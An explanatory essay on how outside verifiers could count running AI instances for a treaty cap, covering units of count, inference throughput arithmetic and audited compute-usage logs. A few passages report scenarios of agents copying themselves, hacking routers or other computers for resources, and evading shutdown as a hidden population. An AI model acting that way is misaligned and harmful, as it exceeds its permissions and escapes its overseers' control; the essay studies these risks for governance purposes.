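# Verifying how many AI instances an actor is running

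## What counts as one running AI and what a count requires

Verifying an AI instance count means checking, from outside, how many copies of its AI systems a company or state (the operator) is running at one time. This would be needed if governments or companies agreed to cap that number, much as arms treaties cap warheads. Inspectors can count warheads because each one is an object in a known place. Running copies of an AI are harder to count because they are patterns of activity in computer chips that start and stop within seconds. If an operator declared one million instances and a rival suspected three million, looking at the machines might not show which number was right, because a hall running three million can look just like a hall running one million.

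A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, sometimes hundreds of billions of them or more. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. A model's context is the text it is currently working with in one conversation or task. Models run on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which hold a working record of each context in memory while the model writes.

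An instance is one running AI as a user or task encounters it: a single context with its own stream of tokens. Operators normally load one set of weights onto a group of accelerators and use it to serve many instances, because the weights take up a lot of memory and the chips have to read through them to produce each token. When contexts are processed together in a batch, the chips read the weights once and add a token to every context. Eight hundred instances may therefore share one copy of the weights, so the everyday phrase "a copy of the AI" can be misleading.

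### One rack, four counts

A single rack of accelerators with one set of weights loaded might be serving 800 contexts. Of these, 750 are ordinary conversations, each with a different person. The other 50 belong to one agent, a system that uses the model to carry out a longer task. One of the 50 contexts plans the work and delegates pieces of it to the other 49, which are sub-agents.

| Unit | Count on this rack | Main weakness as the basis of a cap |
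|---|---|---|
| Loaded sets of weights | 1 | The operator can serve more users without loading anything |
| Simultaneous contexts | 800 | A context can be busy, or waiting for a person to type |
| Persistent agents | 751 at most | The operator decides what belongs to which agent |
| Human-worker equivalents | Hundreds or thousands | Depends on estimates of speed and quality |

Loaded sets of weights matter a good deal for theft, since a thief needs only one, but their number is a poor measure of activity. If the operator spread the same 800 contexts over two racks instead of one, the count would double while the work stayed the same.

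Serving software already has to keep simultaneous contexts separate so that each user gets the right reply. Counting them still requires a rule for idle contexts. When a user pauses without closing a conversation, the operator may keep its record in the accelerators' memory or move it to cheaper storage until the user returns. If only 200 of the 800 contexts are producing tokens at noon, a cap has to specify whether the count is 200 or 800.

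For persistent agents, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which models populations of AI agents the way ecologists model animals, gives the most explicit rule. It counts a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system, and it does not count machines, processes or individual requests to a model. Under this rule the 50 contexts are one agent and the total is 751. But a unit must also be able to help add further units to the population, and a chat about recipes cannot do that, so a strict reading leaves a count of one. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a short essay on AI identity, offers a different test, under which contexts that read and write the same store of notes may deserve to count as a single AI because they can share knowledge and plans. Under either test, the verifier, the party checking the declaration, has to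 know how the contexts relate to one another. An operator close to its limit could assign thousands of contexts to one nominal controller to lower its count.

Human-worker equivalents measure how many people it would take to do the same work, which is probably what an economist or a defense ministry would ask first. The rack is equivalent to 400 people if each context does half a person's work, and to 4,000 if each does five people's work. Inspecting the rack alone can't show how much work each context does.

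In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also had to choose what to count, in order to forecast how many AI systems might be candidates for moral consideration. Shiller considered counting individuals, computations, capacity for welfare and social influence. Because one model on one cluster of chips might provide conversations for a hundred "virtual friends", Shiller counted interfaces as users see them and ignored the hardware. This suits a forecast of how many digital companions people will have, but it suits a cap on running copies less well, because a virtual friend still counts as an individual while its user is asleep and no chip is doing any computation for it.

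### Why no unit is simply correct

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that probe nearby routers, while the household's Alexa coordinates. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defense contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and no one will admit responsibility for the Claude agent that approved one of the routings. It is unclear how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could be one agent, because they were identical at the start, or 18, because each has its own task and memory. The small agents could be actors themselves or only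 extensions of another actor.

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why such questions are hard:

- Agents work in swarms whose members may or may not share one set of goals.
- Models from different companies cooperate on a single task.
- An agent can carry on while its weights, instructions and context all change, like the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced every plank.
- Some instances last for moments and others for years.
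- Copying can duplicate the weights alone or the whole conversation as well, and it leaves no obvious original.
- Outsiders cannot read an AI's goals off its weights and have to infer them from behavior, which can mislead.

Much of this difficulty arises because the three authors want a count that shows whom to hold liable. For that purpose, they distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. A cap on running copies needs something close to thin identity, because the verifier has to establish that a context belongs to a given operator but doesn't need to know the goals of the AI running in it. A count taken at one moment also avoids the ship of Theseus problem and the question of which copy is the original, because it doesn't track anything over time.

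Short lifetimes make instances much harder to count. A batch slot that handles one-minute tasks back to back runs 1,440 instances in a day but never more than one at a time. A cap that didn't specify whether it meant the peak or the daily total would be ambiguous by a factor of more than a thousand, even if nobody cheated.

Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy that does not involve counting copies. They would create a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and answer for itself in court. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the entity's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would risk losing money and computing power if they gave that certificate to an AI with other aims, so Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a unit with reasonably coherent goals. A government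 could count A-corps in a register, as it counts companies, but it would learn little about the number of running copies, because an A-corp could consist of one instance or a million, depending on how much computing power it could pay for.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that there is a single right unit to count. Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after an aspen grove in Utah, where some 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system. Each tree is in a sense an individual, since the others remain standing if it is felled, but by some estimates the grove is also the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit thinks individuals are at least as hard to define among AI systems. The individual could be the conversation, the model behind all its conversations, or the family of models that a company keeps updating under one name. One set of weights can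 support several quite different characters, and training on enough examples could probably move a character to another model's weights. Kulveit also allows that the individual could be a loose collective of all similarly trained AIs.

Kulveit advises researchers to ask whether a conclusion still holds when they change what they count as the individual. Treaty limits should face the same test, and carelessly worded ones would fail it. The rack above complies with a limit of "no more than 100 copies" if a copy is a loaded set of weights, but exceeds it eightfold if a copy is a context. "No more than 100 copies of model X" is also unclear about what counts as the same model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes models that share a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, from models with identical weights. If copies must have identical weights, an operator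 that adjusted the weights slightly for each customer would have no two copies of the same model.

Contexts are the most workable unit to count, though they have no special metaphysical status. Their number at a given moment is definite once a rule settles whether waiting contexts count. They also take up memory and produce tokens, and an operator cannot turn 800 of them into one by changing a label.

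### Why anyone would cap copies

Many copies can do things that a few cannot. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 concurrent agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Their worry is about agents that break into computers and start more agents there. In their model, N agents make a joint attempt to gain resources, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κN new agents on average. Over the same period shutdowns, expired credentials and detection remove μN. The population then changes according to

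τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ],

where τ is the average length of an attempt, so it grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

If agents work alone, each one's chance of success, p, does not depend on the number of agents, N, so only more capable agents can make the population grow. If they collaborate, p rises with N, and there can be a critical population size above which growth begins. For illustration, if μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, growth requires p to be above 0.2, and 50 agents might fall short of that where 5,000 identical agents would not.

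Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, not a forecast. For instance, they hold the loss rate constant, although a larger population might well be easier to detect, which would weaken the effect. Still, the model gives a reason to limit the number of agents even when each agent's capability stays fixed. They recommend "population pacing", which means gradually raising the number of agents in controlled environments while measuring how their collective hacking ability grows.

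A state may also be motivated by fear of a rival's lead in AI labor, especially labor spent on weapons or on building better AI. People who take the moral status of AI seriously care about the number of AIs in itself, and Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s.

### What existing proposals limit

No known law or international agreement limits how many instances an operator may run. Current proposals would mostly limit training runs, chips, or the share of computing power used for different purposes.

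Training has had the most attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites that rule alongside several American laws and bills that use training cost or computation, and explains that such measures are preferred because they track capability, are available early in a model's life, and can be checked by outsiders. Crossing the EU threshold triggers duties, whereas *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ceiling.

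*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would prohibit training above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training from 10^22 FLOP upward, move all but small clusters of chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It would still allow the use of existing AI, which the paper presents as one of the draft's attractions. Inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. An operator could therefore comply fully and still run ten times as many instances as the year before, if it had enough chips.

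More recent ideas concern how a developer divides its computing power, or compute, among different uses. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a rule that would reserve 80% for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. A bill that California State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026 would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they split their compute between risk mitigation, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. The frontier-AI laws already enacted in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

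Limiting the share of resources a developer gives to one use can increase the number of running instances. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage developers to move resources elsewhere, for example into inference and new applications. More inference generally means more instances. An AI agent doing AI research also runs inference, so a verifier who could only tell training from inference could not distinguish that agent from a customer's chatbot. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also targets particular uses. It proposes that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would restrict what instances may do but not how many may run.

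A few proposals come closer to a cap on running AI. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would need new permission after performing a licensed amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. It also describes a hardware limit on how fast a model may run. A token allowance would limit total output but not the number of instances, because an operator could divide it among a few fast instances or many slow ones. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal limits on how much agency a system may have, which would restrict the kind of AI rather than the quantity.

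*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal rules that machines can apply. The rules would set in advance how many copies or sub-agents an AI agent may create, how deep the chain of delegation may go, and which hosts the new agents may run on, because agents replicate too fast for anyone to rule on each case. These rules would limit how agents multiply but would not cap the total number an operator may run. The paper also acknowledges that its proposal cannot stop anyone from copying an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, onto hardware outside the system.

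### Three quantities behind every count

Checking a declared number of instances requires knowing how many chips the operator has, what those chips are doing, and how many instances that work amounts to.

The usual way to add up different accelerators is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. Figures for one operator are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates them for five leading developers from disclosures of power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers rent most of the computing power they use, so a verifier who inspected only the buildings an operator owns could miss most of its fleet.

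Some instances may run on chips that the operator does not know about. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which agents copy themselves, secure their own computing power and evade shutdown. They persist as a "shadow population" while the organization believes it has switched them off. The scenario does not show how often this happens, but it does mean an operator could declare a false number in good faith.

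The second quantity is what the chips are doing. Research on training limits carries over fairly well here, because a verifier of those limits also has to tell training from inference. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, treats the amount of compute and its allocation between training and inference as things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Its list of candidates for verification includes the number of chips, their energy use and location, the data developers train on, and whether an AI is used in a particular industry, such as healthcare or finance, but it does not include a count of instances.

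Methods for verifying training limits help much less with the last step, getting from the amount of work to the number of instances, because verifying training limits doesn't require that step. Suppose inspectors have found every chip and confirmed that the operator has 1,250 racks like the one above, all running inference. At 800 contexts per rack, that makes one million instances, as the operator declared. But if the operator can fit 2,400 contexts on each rack by using a smaller model or accepting slower replies, the same racks run three million instances.

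## Converting computing power into a number of instances

One rack can hold 800 instances or 2,400, depending on how fast the operator runs each one and how much text it keeps in context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides the arithmetic for quantifying the effect of these choices. It models a single rack and scales up to estimate how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. One more division converts its result into a number of instances.

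The rack is a GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Nvidia accelerators so closely that they work as one machine. It can perform 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. Its fast memory holds 13.4 terabytes, and it can move 576 terabytes a second between that memory and the processors. Epoch AI modeled the rack running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and assumed that each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output.

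### Reading and writing

A model first processes the whole input (prefill) and then generates its reply (decode). Each stage takes roughly as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower.

While reading, the chips process all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and store the results for later use in the KV cache, the working record that each context keeps in memory. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. That makes 64 billion operations per token, not counting the work of comparing the token with the rest of the text. For the whole input, this takes the rack about one millisecond per request. Moving the data takes far less time per request, because the rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights only once for the whole batch, in 0.9 milliseconds. Computation therefore limits the speed of the reading stage.

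Writing is different because the model produces its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read all 500 gigabytes of weights again, plus about 280 megabytes of stored context for each instance. Over 1,000 tokens, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds regardless of how many instances share the rack, and reading the context adds half a millisecond per instance. The arithmetic also takes about half a millisecond per instance. Unless the batch is very large, the chips spend most of the writing stage waiting for data.

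Operators exploit this by letting the idle processors read the next requests while the memory is busy with the current replies. The time to serve a batch of B instances is then whichever is longer, the total arithmetic or the total data movement:

T = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

Putting different batch sizes into this formula shows why operators batch at all.

| Instances in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Rack's total output, tokens per second | Speed of each instance, tokens per second |
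|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 7.50 s | 667,000 | 133 |

A hundred instances take only 6% longer than one, because they share each read of the weights. The rack's total token output stops rising at about 870 instances, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each instance added beyond that slows the others down.

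Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a 5-millisecond delay at each step. It also allowed for speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. With these adjustments, it estimates that the rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second.

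### From tokens to instances

The remaining step is a division:

instances = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per instance.

If 870 instances share 400,000 tokens per second, each gets 460. If the operator runs each at 35 instead, the rack holds about 11,400 instances, 13 times as many, with the same hardware and loaded weights. A speed of 35 is not unusual. Epoch AI chose it as roughly the slowest that users find acceptable, and its spot checks of commercial services found GPT-5.5 running at 30 to 35 tokens per second and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60.

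This calculation assumes that the rack's total output stays constant as the number of instances changes. That assumption could fail if the rack runs out of memory or if its output depends on the batch size.

Memory does not limit the number of instances here. *FlashOffloading*, a 2026 paper on serving long contexts, explains that the stored contexts of all running requests have to fit in whatever memory the weights and temporary results leave free. The paper addresses cases where they don't fit, but on this rack Kimi's weights leave about 12.9 terabytes, enough for some 46,000 contexts of 8,000 tokens. The 11,400 instances need only 3.2 terabytes.

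Output is the weaker assumption. The 460 tokens per second is a quotient of two numbers from different stages of the model, since the batch of 870 comes from before the corrections and the 400,000 from after them. Nobody has measured a rack running that way. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has run the same type of rack with Kimi models at many speeds, again with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Its results, in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* and in SemiAnalysis' later comparison of the same chips, are totals per chip that include input tokens. Taking the one-ninth that is output and scaling up to 72 chips gives these figures:

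| Speed of each instance, tokens per second | Rack's output, tokens per second | Instances on the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 101,000 | 4,300 |
| 36 | 101,000 | 2,800 |
| 64 | 72,000 | 1,100 |
| 103 | 12,400 | 120 |
| 141 | 5,900 | 42 |

When each instance runs at 23 to 36 tokens per second, the rack's total output is constant, so slowing the instances lets it run proportionally more of them. At higher speeds, total output falls sharply, because batches are small and the rack reads all the model's weights to serve only a few users. An instance at 460 tokens per second is outside the range altogether. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a specialized program that reached 500 tokens per second on another large model, about three times the speed that Nvidia's newer GB300 racks reach with ordinary serving software.

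At around 35 tokens per second, the measured count is about 2,900 instances and the modeled count is 11,400. This fourfold gap arises partly because the April 2026 tests behind the two slowest rows did not use speculative decoding. Epoch AI also notes that the largest tests it could calibrate against used far fewer chips than a full rack. A verifier should still treat the gap as the current uncertainty in the count, even when the rack, model and speed are all known.

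The collapse at high speed also appears in *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario project by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. It considers 1,000 inference chips of a kind forecast for 2027. They could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second, with the stored contexts filling the memory, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The faster setting runs 440 times fewer copies but produces only about 15 times less total output.

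### Longer contexts

The 8,000-token request suits a chatbot, but agents that write software work with much more text, and this changes the count more than speed does. Epoch AI repeated its calculation for all of the roughly 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

| Input per request | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
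|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input sixteen times longer cuts the output to a fortieth, so a typical rack drops from roughly 12,000 instances to 300. The chips have to process more input before they can generate anything, and the computation needed to compare tokens with one another grows with the square of the length.

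With other models, memory runs out first. *VeriCache* (2026) gives the example of an H100 chip running a model with 32 billion weights. The chip has room for about 50 requests of 2,000 tokens, but only one of 100,000. The memory a context needs depends heavily on the model's design. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, puts a 128,000-token context at about 40 gigabytes in a model built like Llama 3.1 70B. Epoch AI's figures put it at only about 4.5 gigabytes in Kimi K2.6, which compresses the stored context. A verifier who knew the chips and the context length but not the architecture could be wrong by a factor of about nine on memory alone.

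The 500 million figure is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI assumes that the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request, but an agent normally adds a little text to what the rack has already processed and stored. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that in *AgentX*, SemiAnalysis' benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, more than 95% of the context can come from storage. The illustrative session in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* ends with a request of 236,500 tokens, of which the chips have to process only 1,600 from scratch.

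A more direct approach is to measure how many agents a rack can run before it slows down. The test introduced in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays recorded coding tasks, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, and adds simulated agents until their speed falls below a set target. On a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per chip at a target of 30 tokens per second, or about 4,100 for the rack. Epoch AI's 25,000-token figure implies about 4,200 at the same speed. The two counts are close partly by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses more weights per token than Kimi K2.6, which lowers the count, but the agents reuse stored context, which raises it.

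These results are also consistent with the constant-output assumption. NVIDIA's post gives 61,400 agents per megawatt at 30 tokens per second, while the trade site Forkast gives 91,507 for the same type of rack at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents by speed gives total output per megawatt, which differs by less than 1% between the two, although the software may have changed between the results.

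### Agents that are waiting

AgentPerf keeps every simulated agent busy for the whole test, apart from pauses of about a second while a tool runs. Agents in ordinary use wait much more. *CacheWise* (2026), a paper on serving coding agents, sorts their sessions into three states: active on a chip, queued for lack of memory, or inactive while waiting for a user or a tool. Including the queued and inactive sessions can raise the count more than tenfold.

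The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft products. In Microsoft's Deep Research agent, the model was running for only 5.6% of the time that a session's stored context would have to stay in memory to be ready for reuse. An inspector who counted every live session could therefore find about 18 times as many instances as one who counted only the sessions computing at that moment. Microsoft's enterprise chat product had about 349,000 sessions live at once, many of which users had presumably left idle.

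Counting the contexts held in the chips' memory may not show how many instances are running, because the serving software determines which contexts stay there. *TripleKV* (2026) compares what several systems do with an agent's context while the agent waits for a tool. Continuum keeps it on the chip for the whole wait. TokenCake moves it to the server's ordinary memory and brings it back shortly before the agent's expected return. The widely used vLLM lets other requests push it out, to ordinary memory or to disk, and reloads it when the agent's next request arrives. A memory count would therefore include the waiting agent under Continuum but could miss it under the other two.

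An operator could also delete stored contexts before an inspection. This would delay the agents only slightly, because the chips can rebuild each context from the text of the conversation when the agent resumes. Arya and colleagues simulated dropping the stored context of any session idle for more than an hour. The memory needed for Deep Research fell from 502 terabytes to 141, while the share of calls that had to rebuild their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%. The terabyte figures are estimates based on the memory layout of a public model, because Microsoft keeps its own layout confidential.

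A rule based on recent activity would be harder to game. It might count every context that has read or written a token in the past minute. The median gap between calls in the Microsoft data was 6 to 10 seconds, so a one-minute window would cover most pauses within a task. It would also count some instances that had already finished. For example, a batch slot handling ten-second chats back to back would count as six or more instances, though only one ran at a time. A shorter window would reduce this error but miss more waiting agents.

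Sub-agents complicate the count further, even in the benchmarks. SemiAnalysis defines concurrency in AgentX as the number of agent clients, but 44% of the recorded sessions use sub-agents, up to ten at a time. Each sub-agent starts with its own context, so a rack rated at 100 agents in AgentX could briefly be running several hundred instances in the sense used here.

### How many workers

Published estimates of how many AIs a company could run are usually given in human-worker equivalents. They start from tokens, as the conversion above does, but divide by the number of tokens a person gets through in a day.

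In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5, that is 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Usage figures suggested about 20 trillion, from some 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day plus traffic from other companies' software. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

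Deciding how many tokens make up a day's work was harder. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. That makes a working day 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's equivalent workforce 2.4 million to 24 million. The published median of 7 million combines both approaches. Epoch AI also mentions an older method that divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which would give about 100,000 workers.

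*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives a higher estimate, which covers only AI researchers. It takes OpenAI's capacity as 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Chan and colleagues say they follow Epoch AI's method, so the overlap between the two ranges is not independent confirmation.

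Both figures are numbers of equivalent human workers, not instances. One instance writing at 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day, which equals nearly 13 workers by the thinking-speed measure and between 0.4 and 4 by the METR measure. Two governments could therefore agree on how many instances an operator runs and still differ by a factor of 30 on how many people those instances replace. Both estimates also describe capacity, so they would remain the same if half the chips were idle.

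### Which unit to cap

A limit on instances most directly addresses the worries about cooperating agents and about the moral status of AIs, since both depend on the number of instances. It is a poor limit on AI labor, because an operator allowed 1,000 instances could get 30 times as much output by running them at AI 2027's top speed instead of at the slow setting. The limit would also need an activity window and a rule for sub-agents, and operators would have a reason to contest both.

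A cap on tokens per second avoids the problem of speed, because 100 instances use up the same allowance as 1,000 running at a tenth of the speed. The worker estimates all start from tokens per second, so a token cap also comes closer to limiting work done. The drafters would have to specify which tokens count. In the AgentX request described above, the model had 236,500 tokens of context, processed 1,600 of them afresh and generated 390. Depending on the definition, the request counts as 390 tokens, about 2,000 or nearly 237,000. A token from a small model would also count the same as one from a large model unless the cap set separate allowances. Chips do not display how many tokens they have produced, so a token cap relies on the operator's own meters or on new meters that the operator can't tamper with.

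Compute is the easiest of the three to check. Accelerators are physical objects that stay in place for months, and agreements on training would require inspectors to count them anyway. But the amount of compute only loosely limits the number of instances. The same racks support one-fortieth as many instances when inputs grow from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Expressing the chips in H100-equivalents doesn't remove the problem, because newer chips gain more in serving agents than in raw computing power. NVIDIA's figures show 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 rack and 1.4 on the older H200, a ratio of 41. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which AI 2027 puts at about two and a half times the computing power of the H100 and H200. Some of that difference comes from tuning, since NVIDIA prepared the GB300 test itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Tuning also changes over time.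 Artificial Analysis saw the software settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. For the next generation of racks, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a preliminary figure of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, which was still awaiting SemiAnalysis' review. Any table for converting chips into instances would need revising at least with every new chip.

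Compute is currently the best unit for a binding limit because, unlike tokens or instances, a verifier can check it without relying on the operator's meters. Tokens would be better if trustworthy meters existed. A limit on instances makes sense mainly as an additional limit, where the number of agents is itself the danger.

Limiting compute puts operators whose work needs long contexts at a disadvantage. Suppose negotiators want no more than one million instances and, to be safe, assume the highest density, 11,400 instances per rack. They would allow 88 racks. An operator whose requests each brought 128,000 tokens of fresh input could run only about 26,000 instances on those racks. It would have good reason to accept a token meter, since proving how it used its racks could allow it many more.

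## Declared usage records and how auditors check them

An operator that wants a larger allowance because its contexts are long has to prove how it used its racks, starting with its own usage records. AI companies already meter usage to bill customers and divide scarce chips among their teams. An inspector could add up those records and compare the total with the declared number of instances. But the operator under inspection produces the records, so the inspector can rely on them only as far as they can be checked.

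The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has published a detailed plan for such checks. Lifland (2026) argued on November 10, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) turned the idea into a procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They aim to slow the development of more capable models by moving compute out of research, and they designed the procedure to check that move. The procedure would also record much of the information needed to count instances, although it was not designed for that purpose.

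### From the log to a published disclosure

The company first logs all the work its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Dean and Larsen sort this work into four types: research and development, external inference for customers, internal inference for the company's own purposes, and monitoring, in which models check other models' work for misuse. Every entry gives the user, the type of chip and the time window. A research entry also names the code and datasets. An inference entry also gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer has a zero-data-retention contract, under which the company doesn't keep the text.

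The proposal illustrates this with a few made-up entries. One records 41 million tokens run through a model called m5 under a customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software. Another records 52,000 tokens used on a smaller model by a person logged in to an app. A third records 41 million tokens read by a misuse classifier, presumably the same tokens as in the first entry.

The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work by purpose. AI classifiers and people would do the sorting together. Dean and Larsen care most about whether work makes AI more capable, and they count any work that does as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains through work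 it excludes.

Idle chips come next, including spares kept in case of failure, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. The company then publishes the shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks. The proposal includes a sample disclosure and a second version showing how the shares would look after the company moved compute out of capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
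|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output also feeding training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The shift would raise the share of compute used by instances serving customers from 21% to 52%. If the number of instances per unit of compute stayed the same, there would be about two and a half times as many of these instances.

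The published shares leave a wide range for the total number of instances. Internal inference has no separate row because it falls under the two kinds of R&D. Before the shift, the rows that are certainly inference add up to 25%, including the classifiers. If all the R&D were inference too, the figure would be 93%. An operator with 5,000 racks and 800 instances on each busy rack could therefore be running between 1 million and 3.7 million instances. Adding a row for internal inference would remove most of this uncertainty, and the company could fill it in from the log it already keeps.

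Converting all usage to H100-equivalents also hides which types of chip were used. An operator that moved its customers from H200 chips to GB300 racks could report the same number of H100-equivalents while running about 16 times as many agents. To count instances, a verifier would need the hours for each type of chip, which are in the log but not in the published shares.

### What the log would have to add

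| Information | In the proposed log? | Use in counting instances |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and GPU-hours | Yes | Limits how many instances could have run |
| Model | Yes, for inference and monitoring | Determines the work and memory each instance needs |
| User | Yes | Shows who was responsible, but one API key may stand for one person or a million |
| Tokens and time window | Yes, for inference and monitoring | Give an average count if the speed is known |
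| Input and output tokens separately | Not listed | Needed because the chips handle them at very different speeds |
| Start and stop time of each context | Not listed | Would give the exact count at any moment |
| Number of simultaneous contexts | Not listed | Is the count itself |
| Which agent started which | For internal work only | Would group sub-agents with their controller |

The instance count estimated from the entry with 41 million tokens depends heavily on the missing information. Suppose the time window was one hour and the tokens were all output, written at 35 per second. Dividing 41 million by 3,600 seconds and then by 35 gives an average of 325 instances. If eight-ninths of the tokens were input, as in Epoch AI's model of a chatbot, the average is only 36. Even a correct average is a poor guide to the peak, since an average of 325 could mean 325 instances running for the whole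 hour or 19,500 running for a single minute.

Start and stop times would settle this. If context i starts at time s_i and ends at e_i, then

instances at time t = the number of contexts with s_i ≤ t < e_i.

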